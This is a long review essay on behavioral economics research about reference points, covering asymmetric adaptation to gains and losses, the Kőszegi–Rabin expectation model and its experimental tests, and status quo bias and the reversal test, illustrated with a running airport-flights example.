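With an exponent of 0.5, the method can create some asymmetry by itself. An American student who always asked for the average final price would appear to shift by $6.27 after a gain and $5.73 after a loss. This difference of about $0.55 is roughly a third of the American gap in the second paid game. Arkes and colleagues checked 56 combinations of exponent and loss aversion for each culture and found larger shifts after gains in all of them, so the asymmetry does not depend on one choice of parameters. However, all 56 checks use the same equation.

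The method of inference also makes it hard to tell how money affects the asymmetry. In the first study, the gap fell from $1.73 to $0.59, but it was already down to $0.89 in the unpaid coin-flip problem, so most of the decline came with the switch to selling prices, before any money was at stake. In the second study, the American gap was larger in the paid game ($1.70) than in the questionnaire ($1.07).

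Finally, both methods assume that each person has a single reference point that has moved some distance from the purchase price. Baillon and colleagues found that people use different kinds of reference points. The most common were the status quo and the security level, which is the best outcome a person can be sure of getting. An average shift of $5 could therefore come from a mix of people who always use the current price and people who always use the purchase price.

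### One shift or a lasting difference?

Arkes and colleagues often describe adaptation to gains as faster, but they measured the reference point only once after each price change. The questionnaire shares of 71% for gains and 42% for losses could both eventually rise to 100%, or they could be permanent.

Lee and colleagues made repeated measurements, though only for losses. They gave 111 students at a Dutch university a falling stock to hold or sell over up to ten periods. In each period, students stated the price that would satisfy them and the price at which they would sell if the stock rose. The researchers used changes in these prices to track the reference point. Students adapted more when the total loss was larger and when they had been losing for longer. A single measurement soon after a loss may therefore miss much of the adaptation that follows.

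Mattos and Poirier (2013), in *Formation and Adaptation of Reference Prices in Grain Marketing*, used similar questions to study both gains and losses, with farmers rather than students. They visited 75 grain producers in Manitoba, whose average age was 47, and asked them to sell a wheat crop over ten simulated months. Each month the farmers saw a new price and stated the price that would satisfy them. The sales were hypothetical, but the farmers were entered in a draw for $400.

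A $1 rise in the market price over a month raised the farmers' satisfactory price by 49 cents, and a $1 fall lowered it by 24.7 cents. This is the best independent support for the asymmetry, partly because it does not depend on the value function or on matching one feeling to another. However, the satisfactory price is closer to a target than to a neutral point. It averaged $8.02 while the market price averaged $6.87, and the farmers did not change it in at least half of the months.

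Their reference prices also fell as the season went on, regardless of what the market did. Mattos and Poirier estimate this drift at 1.8 cents a month when prices were generally rising and 5.8 cents when they were generally falling. Over nine months, the drift outweighs the asymmetry. If the market price rises by $1 between September and June, the estimates imply that the satisfactory price rises by about 31 cents, because the market adds 47 cents and the drift subtracts 16. If the market price falls by $1, the satisfactory price falls by about 78 cents, 26 from the market and 52 from the drift.

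So by June, the farmers had adapted more to the loss. They may have gradually accepted lower prices, as the Dutch students did, or lowered their targets because they were running out of time to sell. Either way, a larger immediate response to gains does not necessarily mean that people stay aware of losses for longer.

Arkes and colleagues argue that a reference point that rises more readily than it falls will eventually approach the highest past price, which would explain Gneezy's result. But if the price kept alternating between $30 and $36, a reference point adapting at the questionnaire rates would move between about $33 and $35.10. That is higher than it would be with equal rates for gains and losses, but still below the peak. The peak also had only a small influence in the experiment by Baucells and colleagues, which counts against the prediction.

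Overall, an immediate asymmetry seems likely, since several methods point the same way. Its size is very uncertain, and it may not last.

### Changes that bring both benefits and costs

The asymmetry matters most when the same change brings both benefits and costs. Suppose an airport adds flights in equal steps. Each step gives a resident 10 units of convenience and 6 units of noise, and she gets used to the convenience and the noise separately. The questionnaire shares can serve as illustrative adaptation rates per step, although the experiments did not measure them.

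In a long series of equal steps, the felt gap just after each step settles at the step size divided by the adaptation rate, which is about 1.4 steps for the benefits (1/0.71) and 2.4 steps for the costs (1/0.42). The resident then feels 14.1 units of convenience and 14.3 units of noise. The benefit was clearly larger after the first step, but now the two are about equal. If loss aversion gives the noise any extra weight, she will feel worse off than her reference point, although every step brought more convenience than noise.

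The result depends greatly on which experiment the rates come from. In the first paid game, the rates were 0.99 for gains and 0.89 for losses. With those rates, the felt benefit would settle at 10.1 and the felt cost at 6.7. The resident would then feel little more than the latest step, and the benefit would still be clearly larger than the cost.

Even at the questionnaire rates, the resident won't necessarily oppose the next step. Because of diminishing sensitivity, added noise affects her less when she has not yet got used to the earlier noise. She would accept the first step if her loss-aversion coefficient were below about 1.57, as in the earlier example with the same numbers. Late in the series, that limit rises to about 1.72. A resident with a coefficient of 1.3 would be unhappy about the flights overall and still prefer to have the next one. So lasting awareness of costs might lead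 residents to complain about the total without refusing any step.

If costs stay noticeable for longer than benefits, people should be less likely to overlook harm that builds up gradually. But this applies only to costs that they feel as losses. Each new flight, for example, also slightly raises the chance of a crash over the town. The resident may feel no loss from this added risk until a crash happens, however slowly she adapts to losses.

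## Expectations as reference points

The rules in the last two sections move the reference point only after an outcome has occurred, but people also adjust to changes they see coming. An employee who learns in June that her pay will rise in January may be used to the idea by Christmas, so the raise itself brings little pleasure. Similarly, if people in a long series of changes come to expect the next step, it may look small to them when it comes. If their reference point moved only to the latest state, they would still give the next step full weight.

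### The Kőszegi–Rabin model

The leading theory of expectation-based reference points comes from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). They divide a person's total utility into two parts:

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what she gets and r is her reference point. The first part, m(c), is consumption utility, or what the outcome is worth to her in itself. The second part is gain–loss utility, which is the only part prospect theory includes. The function μ has the same general shape as prospect theory's value function.

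In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's reference point is the set of beliefs she held about the outcome between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome occurred. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend therefore feels worse than someone who never planned to go, though neither has lost anything she owned.

Suppose that consumption utility equals the size of an improvement, and that gain–loss utility counts a gain once and a loss double. An improvement of 6 then has these values:

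| What she expected | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 6 | +6 | 12 |
| An improvement of 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| An even chance of 0 or 10 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| An improvement of 10 | 6 | −8 | −2 |

In the third row, she compares the outcome with both possibilities. It is a gain of 6 compared with nothing and a loss of 4 compared with 10, and each comparison gets half the weight.

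The person who expected 10 is disappointed, but she wouldn't want to give the improvement back. Without it she would fall 10 short of her expectation and have a total of −20, so the improvement is worth 18 to her, compared with only 12 to someone who expected nothing. People can therefore be disappointed by a step and still strongly object to losing it.

When a change is fully expected, the outcome equals the reference point, so gain–loss utility is zero and only consumption utility remains. A person can therefore adapt to an announced change before it happens, even a change for the worse. A tenant who has known for a year that her rent will rise may feel no loss on the day it does, though she pays just as much as a tenant who had no warning.

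When things improve in steps of 10, someone who never expects the next step feels a gain of 10 each time. Someone who expects each step feels no gain, and someone who expects steps of 15 feels a loss of 10 each time. If the steps shrink from 10 to 8, 6 and 4, someone who always expects the next step to match the last will be disappointed three times in a row, although things have improved by 28 in total. The same would apply to people who expect each new AI model to improve as much as the one before.

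Kőszegi and Rabin would not expect such mistakes to last, because they assume people forecast correctly. But even correct forecasts leave some disappointment when the size of a step is uncertain. Suppose each step is equally likely to be 4 or 16. When each outcome is compared with both possibilities, the small step has a gain–loss utility of −12 and the large step +6, so the average is −3. By this measure, a series of uncertain improvements would feel slightly disappointing on average.

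### Plans that people will carry out

A person's expectations depend partly on what she plans to do, and what she does depends on her expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this circularity by requiring her expectations and actions to be consistent. In a personal equilibrium, she expects to follow a plan, and following it is her best choice when that expectation is her reference point.

Their main example is a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her, she knows the price is $80, and losses again count double. If she expects to buy them, buying gives her $60 of shoes for $80, a total of −20. If she changes her mind, she feels a gain of $80 in money and a loss of $60 in shoes, which counts as 120, for a total of −40, so she buys. But if she expects not to buy, not buying gives her 0 and buying gives her −120, so she doesn't buy. Both plans are personal equilibria,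 and which one she follows depends only on what she expected to do.

With these numbers, she always buys below $40 and never buys above $90. In between, either plan confirms itself.

Kőszegi and Rabin narrow this range by assuming that she picks the best plan among those she would carry out, which they call a preferred personal equilibrium. At $80 she would plan not to buy, since not buying gives her 0 and buying gives her −20. When everything is certain, a person who plans this way chooses as if she had no reference point, so the buyer here buys only if the price is below $60.

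A resident who foresees each in a series of harmful steps, such as new night flights, may feel no loss when it comes, but that doesn't by itself make her accept it. If she could vote on each flight and planned well, she would still vote against any that left her worse off. She might accept a flight if she had come to expect to accept it, as the shopper does at $80.

### News about the future

In the 2006 model, a person feels gains and losses only when the outcome arrives. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) added gains and losses from news. When a person learns something about a future period, she compares her new beliefs with her old ones and feels the difference at once, with a weight between 0 and 1. Kőszegi and Rabin think this weight is most plausibly larger when the event is nearer.

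Suppose the weight is 0.5 for an event a year away. An improvement of 6 announced a year ahead then produces a felt gain of 3 on the day of the announcement and none on the day it arrives. A loss of 10 announced a year ahead produces a felt loss of 10 at the announcement, while the same loss without warning would produce a felt loss of 20. Early notice therefore makes the reaction to a step earlier and weaker.

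The model also implies that people dislike receiving information piece by piece, because their beliefs may fluctuate along the way. Suppose a worker will receive a bonus 10 lower than she expected, and news has full weight. If she hears it all at once, the loss counts as 20. If she first hears that the company has cut the bonus by 10, then that it has restored 6, and then that it has cut 6 again, the total is −20 + 6 − 12 = −26.

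Steady bad news is different, because two announcements of a cut of 5 have a combined value of −20, the same as one announcement of a cut of 10. The two announcements are worse only if people also have diminishing sensitivity. With an exponent of 0.88, one loss of 10 has a value of −15.2, and two separate losses of 5 have a combined value of −16.5. On this account, people should feel a harmful change more strongly when it comes as a series of surprises than when they learn all of it at the start.

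Experiments on these predictions have had mixed results. *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility* (Smith, 2018) cites Zimmermann (2015), who found little support for a preference for receiving information all at once, but also Falk and Zimmermann (2017), who found that people disliked fluctuations in their beliefs.

### Does a higher expected payment make people work harder?

Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2011) ran one of the first direct tests of the 2006 model. They had 120 people count the zeros in tables of 150 digits, a task they chose because it was boring and pointless. Participants accumulated 20 cents for each correct table and could stop whenever they liked. Each then had an even chance of receiving those accumulated earnings or a fixed payment, which was €3 for one group and €7 for the other.

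Someone who has earned €5 and might get a fixed payment of €7 instead would feel a loss if she received only her earnings, so she has a reason to keep counting. If the fixed payment is €3, she has a reason to stop, because earning more would only make getting €3 feel worse. Consistent with this, the €7 group worked longer (p = 0.044) and earned more (p = 0.046) than the €3 group.

Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, doubts that this is good evidence for the model. Each group knew of only one fixed payment, and people may have taken it as a hint about how much they should earn. Part of the difference between the groups also came from people who earned less than €3 or more than €7, where the model predicts no difference. When Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 318 people, the effect on earnings was 36% of the original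 size and could have been due to chance (p = 0.160). Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu note that the original results could also be explained by people using the best outcome they can be sure of getting as their reference point.

In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) ran versions of the experiment that largely avoid the problem of hints, because everyone knew that the fixed payment could be either $0 or $14 and only the probabilities differed between groups. If people follow their preferred plan, the model predicts that average earnings rise steadily with the chance of getting $14. But according to Heffetz, they were $7.35 when that chance was one in eight, $4.86 at two in eight and $8.34 at three in eight.

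Heffetz knows of no model that explains the dip in the middle. The dip also conflicts with standard economic theory, under which these probabilities should not affect effort. The groups had only about 30 people each, so I would not rely much on the exact pattern, but the results clearly don't support the model.

### Does expecting to keep something make it harder to give up?

Other experiments test whether people become attached to things they expect to keep. Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave 45 people a mug and told them they might later be able to exchange it for a pen. A coin flip decided whether the chance of this was 10% or 90%. Of those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug when asked, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance.

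The result seems to depend a great deal on the procedure. In an earlier version with 63 people, Ericson and Fuster did not show participants that the probability was random, and the result reversed: 38% of those with a low chance of exchange kept the mug, compared with 71% of those with a high chance. Participants may have taken a low chance of exchange as a sign that the pen was worth more. Heffetz and List (2014) later used a transparent coin flip with 560 people and found no significant effect of expectations. Their results ruled out a difference as large as the 34 points in Ericson and Fuster's preferred version.

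Ericson and Fuster also asked people to put a price on an item, and this result replicated somewhat better. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 262 people instead of the original 112 and found an effect 69% as large (p = 0.055).

Smith tested whether an expectation still matters after it has proved wrong. Students drew a marble from a bag for a 10% or 70% chance of winning a water bottle. Once they knew whether they had won, they named the highest price they would pay for a bottle or the lowest price at which they would sell the one they had won. Smith's formulas show what the model predicts if the earlier chance of winning is still the reference point. For a bottle worth $10 in itself, with losses counted double, the prices are:

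| Chance of winning | Buyer's highest price | Seller's lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.00 | $10.50 |
| 70% | $9.00 | $13.50 |

If expectations act as reference points, the students' earlier chance of winning should have affected their prices almost as much as ownership did. Ownership raised their prices considerably, but a higher chance of winning had only a small effect, which could easily be random variation. The students may never have adopted the expectation as a reference point, or they may have dropped it within minutes of the draw.

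Kőszegi and Rabin don't specify how quickly a new expectation becomes a reference point. They suggest that someone who has long expected to receive $100, and learns five minutes beforehand that she won't, will still feel the loss five minutes later. But Heffetz points out that experimenters often give people only about five minutes to form a new expectation. He proposes that an expectation has to sink in before it becomes a reference point, and that this may take minutes in a laboratory and much longer when someone has held the old expectation for years.

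To test this idea, Heffetz gave people a water bottle or a chocolate bar and told them a die roll would decide whether they could exchange it. Some first rolled a die 18 times and colored a square for each result, to experience the odds that applied to them. Others did the same exercise with irrelevant odds. Heffetz then combined the results with those of similar experiments by Heffetz and List (822 people in total) and measured how much more often people chose an item when they already owned it.

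After the relevant exercise, ownership raised this share by 20 percentage points among people who would probably have to keep their item, and by 2 points among those who would probably have a choice. This is the direction the model predicts. Without the relevant exercise, the figures were 7 and 21 points, the opposite pattern. The contrast is suggestive (p = 0.02), but similar exercises made no significant difference in two experiments with the table-counting task. If Heffetz is right, a notice people read once may do little to prepare them for a change, even if they understand it perfectly.

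### Comparing six rules

Baillon and colleagues estimated which of six reference-point rules each person used, rather than testing one theory at a time. The 139 participants, students and employees at a university in Moldova, each made 70 choices between gambles. One in three played one of their choices for real money, and their mean winnings were more than half the average weekly salary.

The rules can imply very different reference points for the same choice. Suppose gamble A offers an even chance of 100 or nothing, and gamble B offers a 25% chance of 75 and a 75% chance of 25.

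| Rule | Reference point |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 |
| Security level: the better of the two worst outcomes | 25 |
| The worse of the two best outcomes | 75 |
| The single most likely outcome | 25 |
| Expected value | 50 for A, 37.5 for B |
| The gamble itself | All its outcomes, weighted by probability |

The status quo and the security level together described more than 60% of the participants. The two rules based on expectations described about 20%.

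This result is evidence against expectations as a general reference point, but it isn't a direct test of the Kőszegi–Rabin model. Kőszegi and Rabin intended the last rule for decisions made long before the outcome, such as buying insurance. Participants in Moldova had just seen each pair of gambles, so they had little time to get used to any expectation. Baillon and colleagues also left out the version in which people use the gamble they prefer as the reference point for both, because they could not estimate it with their method.

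### People who weigh gains more than losses

*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Earlier researchers had designed their tests as if everyone were loss averse. But some people are gain-seeking, meaning they give gains more weight than losses, and the model predicts they will respond to expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people. An average over both groups can therefore hide the effect.

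Their first experiment, with 500 participants in San Diego, used the tedious task of transcribing blurry Greek text. To measure attitudes to gains and losses, they asked each person how many rows she would transcribe at various rates of pay, some certain and some uncertain. A loss-averse person offers less work when her pay is uncertain, even if the average pay is the same. Of the 453 people with usable answers, 71% were estimated to be loss averse and 29% gain-seeking, although half of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish between the two.

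Participants then chose how much to work in two further situations. In both, they had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents per row. In the high-expectations situation they also had a 45% chance of a fixed $20 and a 5% chance of nothing, and in the low-expectations situation these two chances were reversed. The model implies the following value for one more row of work:

| Loss-aversion coefficient | Low expectations | High expectations |
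|---|---|---|
| 2 (loss averse) | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| 1 (neutral) | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 12 cents | 8 cents |

People worked about 26% more on average when expectations were high, and the increase tended to be larger for those who were more loss averse, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Gain-seeking people also worked slightly more, although the model predicts they would work less.

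The second experiment is more striking because the average effect was zero. In Bonn, 1,024 participants received one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could exchange it for the other. Some could choose freely, while others knew they had a 50% chance of having to exchange regardless of their choice. A loss-averse person in the second group should be more willing to exchange, because agreeing to exchange removes the uncertainty about which object she will end up with, while a gain-seeking person should be less willing.

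In each condition, 38% agreed to exchange. But the researchers had already estimated each person's loss aversion from their attitude to a different pair of objects, and this estimate predicted how they responded to the chance of a forced exchange. In the regression, that chance raised willingness to exchange by about 10 percentage points for a person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 and lowered it by about 23 points for a person with a coefficient of 0.5. The effect changed direction at a coefficient of about 1.5, whereas the model predicts 1.

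These results are good evidence that expectations affect choices, since a reference point fixed at the current state predicts no such pattern. They also show how an experiment like Heffetz and List's could find no average effect. But the earlier experiments did not measure loss aversion in this way, so the explanation remains untested for them. The explanation also fits the dip in Gneezy and colleagues' results less well. In Campos-Mercade and colleagues' effort model, with their estimate of average responsiveness to pay, a mixture of loss-averse and gain-seeking people would not work least at the middle probability.

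A person's attitude to losses also seems to vary between settings. Loss aversion in lottery choices correlated at only 0.09 with loss aversion in the transcription task, and did not predict how people responded to expectations.

### Expectations or the current state?

People often expect to keep what they have, so their expectations and the status quo often give the same reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that this is true of nearly all the experiments that seem to support the status quo as the reference point. The two differ when people expect to trade. In a 2003 field experiment by John List, experienced sports card collectors were much less reluctant than inexperienced ones to exchange an item they had just received. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that the experienced collectors expected to part with it.

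Expectations probably describe behavior better as reference points when people have planned on an outcome for some time, as they often do with wages, prices and regular purchases. The current state seems to describe it better when a choice comes up suddenly, or when an expectation rests only on a probability that someone has just explained. Possession also had a separate effect in several of these experiments, as with Smith's water bottles.

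A person's reference point depends partly on when they start thinking about a change. In *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, März (2016) found that a simple change in how an experimenter presents a decision can change when people first focus on it, and so change their reference point. For example, if an airport publishes its plans for night flights a year ahead, a resident who never reads them will still judge the first flight against the quiet of the night before.

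Over a long series of changes, even that resident may come to rely more on expectations. If the airport adds a flight every spring, she will probably expect the tenth one, and it may bother her less than the first did, even if she hasn't got used to the other nine. If the airport adds no flight that year, she may feel she has gained something, although the nights are as noisy as before.

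## Status quo bias when the status quo keeps changing

After a change, people may come to prefer the new state simply because it is now the status quo. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests a test for this bias. If a person would stop preferring an option on learning that it was not the status quo, her preference probably shows the bias.

This test doesn't rule out every ordinary reason for staying put. Suppose a woman keeps her phone company although a rival has a cheaper plan. She may want to avoid a cancellation fee, which is a switching cost, or she may know that her phone works at home and be unsure of the rival's coverage, which is reasonable caution. Both reasons depend on which company she is with now, but neither is a bias. She may also have done nothing because she never opened the rival's letter. To isolate the bias, a researcher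 has to remove the fee, describe both plans equally well and ask her to choose.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is irrational, while Nebel leaves open whether it is irrational. Nebel's definition suits the experiments better, because it is easier to show that people favor the status quo than to show that they are wrong to do so.

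### Choosing with and without a status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser coined the term "status quo bias" in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) and ran the first controlled experiments on it. They gave 486 students, most of them in business school, a set of hypothetical decisions. Each question had a neutral version, in which no option was the status quo, and other versions in which one option was the status quo and the rest were changes from it. Each student saw only one version of each question.

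In one question, a government commission had to divide a fixed budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. The table shows how often students chose each split.

| Cars–highways | As the status quo | In the neutral version | When another split was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

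The 70–30 split was almost three times as popular when it was current policy as in the neutral version. This was one of the largest effects in the study, and only 28 students answered the neutral version. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore pooled the data from six questions and fitted a simple rule:

S = 0.17 + 0.83N

Here N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, and S is the share who choose it when it is the status quo. Each rival option keeps 83% of its neutral share, so about one in six people who would have chosen something else stay with the status quo. If two options are equally popular in the neutral version, about 59% of people choose the one presented as the status quo and 41% choose the other.

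Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, registered their hypotheses and methods, then repeated four of the questions with Americans recruited online. A first sample of 311 answered the budget question and one about the color of a new car. A second sample of 316 answered these and two more, about investing an inheritance and choosing between academic jobs. Three of the four scenarios strongly supported the bias. In the budget question, the odds of choosing a given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was current policy as when another split was.

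The exception was car color, where the bias was weak or absent. Xiao and colleagues point out that a buyer can change the color by asking the dealer and knows what she will get. In the other scenarios, participants could imagine costs or risks that the question didn't mention. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also concede that a student might keep the safety budget, assuming that someone had chosen it for good reason. So the budget question, which showed the strongest bias in the replication, may partly measure reasonable caution.

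### Health plans and retirement savings

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. In 1986, Harvard University offered its employees eight health plans. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had been the most popular at the start of the decade, but newer employees mostly preferred other plans. Among those aged 21 to 31, only 6% of recent enrollees had the Blue Cross plan, compared with 27% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 25% and 50%.

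Only 3% to 4% of employees switched plans in an ordinary year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that it would have taken more than ten times as many transfers to bring longer-standing employees' choices close to those of new employees.

Bias may not explain all of this difference. Employees who had been with Blue Cross for years may have had doctors they wanted to keep, which is a good reason not to switch. When Harvard introduced a cheaper version of the plan that preserved the choice of doctor, 466 people, about 5% of all enrollees, moved to it from the standard plan within a year. They were apparently willing to change as long as most of the plan stayed the same.

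Data on a retirement scheme for university staff are weaker evidence. Its 850,000 members divided their contributions between a stock fund and a fund of mainly bonds and loans, and could change the division every year at no cost. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, but the rest may still have preferred their original choice, since new members of the same age made similar choices. Among people in their thirties, for example, 49% of new members and 48% of existing ones divided their contributions equally.

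### Explanations of the bias

Researchers have proposed many causes of status quo bias, and several could operate at once. Five of these causes imply different conditions under which the bias should weaken.

| Explanation | The bias should weaken when |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion | leaving the status quo involves no loss |
| Inertia | people have to make an active choice |
| Regret over actions | nobody will learn how the other options would have turned out |
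| Limited attention | there are only a few options |
| Ambiguity | people know equally much about every option |

Loss aversion can produce status quo bias when a change brings both a gain and a loss. Gal (2006) argues in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that inertia alone is enough to produce it, because people's preferences are often too vague to move them to change. For instance, someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7.

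Gal asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could swap it, with almost no effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% chose to keep their own. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, since a person who swaps one quarter for another loses nothing. Unless the students were just avoiding the small effort of swapping, the experiment shows that status quo bias can occur without loss aversion. It doesn't show how much of the bias is due to inertia when the options differ in ways people care about.

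Regret could also favor the status quo, because people tend to blame themselves more for a bad outcome when they caused it by doing something new. An investor who sells her old stocks, for example, can find out later that they would have done better. But the bias was strong in both studies' safety budget question, where nobody would find out what a different budget would have achieved, so it does not seem to depend on this kind of regret.

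If limited attention causes status quo bias, people may examine only a few alternatives to the option they already understand, and the bias should grow with the number of options. Some later experiments found a smaller bias, or none, when people had fewer options. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the same rule fitted choices between two, three and four options.

*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) tested how status quo bias is affected by ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds. In the experiment, 143 students compared a gamble that paid $10 or $4 with a series of others, first on equal terms and then after receiving the $10-or-$4 gamble as their own. Each payment depended on the color of a chip drawn from a bag, and the students knew the mix of colors in only some of the bags.

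Owning a gamble raised the probability that students chose it by 10 to 12 percentage points when they knew the odds of only one of the two gambles, but made no significant difference when they knew the odds of both or neither. Caution about unknown odds can't explain this, because students also held on to a gamble with unknown odds when the alternative had known ones. Loss aversion can't easily explain it either, since it would produce a bias in every case. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the bias depends on how dissimilar the options are. With only about 36 students per condition, though, the experiment could have missed a small bias when students knew the odds of both gambles or neither.

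### When a step becomes the new status quo

A preference for the current state should slow change, so it seems unlikely to make change accumulate. Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions illustrates this difficulty. Students acting as a water commissioner decided how much water to give a town in a drought. When the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, their average answers were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively.

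Suppose each answer became the next commissioner's status quo. Starting from 300,000, the allocation would fall to 200,000, then to 183,000, and settle at roughly 175,000. Starting from 100,000, it would rise to 153,000 and settle at about the same level. The bias would delay the change but barely affect the final allocation. For change to accumulate in one direction, something else has to keep driving it, such as competition between companies or an authority that keeps adding steps. Status quo bias can then contribute by making each step hard to reverse.

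Samuelson and Zeckhauser found such an effect in a question about office space. One group imagined that their firm was in an older building and stated how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, more convenient one. Another group imagined that the firm was already in the newer building and stated the rent cut they would need to move back. The new landlord would cover the moving costs either way. On average, the first group would pay an extra 10.1% of the newer building's rent, while the second group would need a cut of 22.4%. The second group, who would have to give up the better building, valued the difference between the buildings more than twice as much.

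Loss aversion could explain this, but only if the reference point has moved far enough. In the earlier example, a person would refuse a step that brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 6 under the 1992 formula. If someone else imposes the step and her reference point then adapts fully, undoing it would mean losing 10 and regaining 6. That has a value of −12.2, so she would refuse that too.

She would prefer to keep this step once her reference point had moved about 18% of the way. If the step instead brought a gain of 6 and a loss of 10, her reference point would have to move about 82% of the way before she would keep it. At the lower loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31 that Walasek and colleagues found, she would want to undo this harmful step even after adapting fully. So loss aversion can easily protect a step whose gains exceed its losses, but it protects a harmful one only if people are strongly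 loss averse and have almost completely adapted.

People may also hold on to a step they chose themselves after the reason for it has gone. In another task, students leased aircraft for an airline over two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the version with the clearest results, 87% of those who expected a good first year chose a large fleet. When they then expected a bad second year, 79% still chose a large or nearly as large one. Only 62% of the students who expected a bad year first chose a large fleet. Inertia is a less obvious explanation here than in the coin experiment, because the students had to choose a fleet again for the second year.

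The bias can preserve a cut as well as an expansion. Students who had first chosen for a bad year were less likely to lease a large fleet when conditions improved. But the effect was statistically significant in only two of the four versions of the task, so the evidence for this kind of persistence is modest.

People may also resist a small change less than a large one if, as Maltz and Romagnoli suggest, they resist dissimilar options most. The Harvard employees who moved to a cheaper version of their own health plan fit this idea. People could then accept a series of small changes with little resistance, even though the final state would have seemed very different to them at the start. But neither study followed people through a series of changes, and the Harvard employees may have switched simply because the new plan offered the same doctors for less money.

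### When stopping is the departure

The status quo can be a course of action as well as a state, so a preference for it can favor further change. Suppose an airport adds one night flight every spring and now has ten. A resident who wants to preserve the current state would keep the number at ten, while one who wants to preserve the current course would let the airport add an eleventh. Similarly, if an AI company has scheduled the release of its next model, releasing it continues the present course and cancelling it departs from that course.

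The rule that Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted suggests how much this could matter. Suppose 45% of residents would support another flight in a neutral vote. If each new flight needed their approval, support would fall to about 37% and the airport could not add it. If the flight went ahead unless residents voted to stop it, about 54% would let it through. The same residents could therefore end up with no more flights or one more every year, depending on whether the status quo was the current number of flights or the yearly increase. This assumes that a rule estimated from choices with a fixed status quo also applies when the status quo is a steady increase.

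Several kinds of evidence suggest that people favor the option they will get if they do nothing. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two American states in the early 1990s. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had a full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower premium, 75% kept it. In New Jersey, where they had to pay extra for the full right, only 20% bought it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

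People also seem to continue some public projects when they should stop. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute such cases partly to sunk costs, the money and effort that people have already spent and cannot recover. They mention the Teton Dam in Idaho. After it failed, investigators found that the responsible federal agency had never stopped building a dam once construction had begun, even when safety flaws were discovered.

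However, it can be reasonable to finish a project that was a mistake to start. If a dam costs $100 million and is worth $80 million, nobody should start it. But once the agency has spent $50 million, it would still gain by finishing, because another $50 million gets it a dam worth $80 million. So persistence alone doesn't show a bias. Ignoring serious safety flaws is better evidence, but a few dramatic examples can't show how common the bias is.

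None of this directly shows that people treat a rising course as the status quo. In most of the experiments and in the insurance example, the current state was also what would continue if nobody acted, so a preference for either would give the same result. People may instead prefer inaction, which is known as omission bias. Xiao and colleagues treat omission bias as separate from status quo bias and cite some evidence that the two operate independently.

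If the steps arrive by default, inaction would be enough to let change accumulate. A resident with no clear preference between ten flights and eleven has little reason to request or oppose the extra one. If she also has no clear preference between eleven and twelve, she won't oppose the next flight either, even if she would clearly have preferred ten to fifteen. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare residents who must act to stop a yearly increase with residents who must choose whether to continue or stop it.

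### The reversal test

If people resist both a further step and its reversal, they might be biased or they might have found the best level. Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to help tell which. Their main example was opposition to a safe technology for raising human intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse overall.
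2. She thinks that lowering it would also make things worse.
3. She must therefore think that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. When a quantity can take many values, usually only a few are local optima, so the present level is unlikely to be one by chance.
5. She therefore owes others a reason for thinking that it is. If she has none, they may suspect status quo bias.

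The fourth premise is weak when someone has already adjusted the quantity with care. A family that has spent a winter finding the right setting for its thermostat has good reason to reject both a higher and a lower one. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about evolution, which has probably brought the human heart close to the best size for the body. They also accept that the cost or risk of a change can justify keeping the status quo, though they don't think it does so for intelligence. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that people can answer its challenge in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they claim.

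When the status quo keeps changing, a person's earlier answers make the test more informative. Suppose a resident preferred five night flights to either four or six when the airport had five, and prefers ten to either nine or eleven now that it has ten. Either number could be the best for her, but the best number is very unlikely to have risen in step with the schedule by coincidence. She may have learned that the flights are harmless or arranged her life around them. Otherwise, she probably prefers whatever number is current because it is the status quo.

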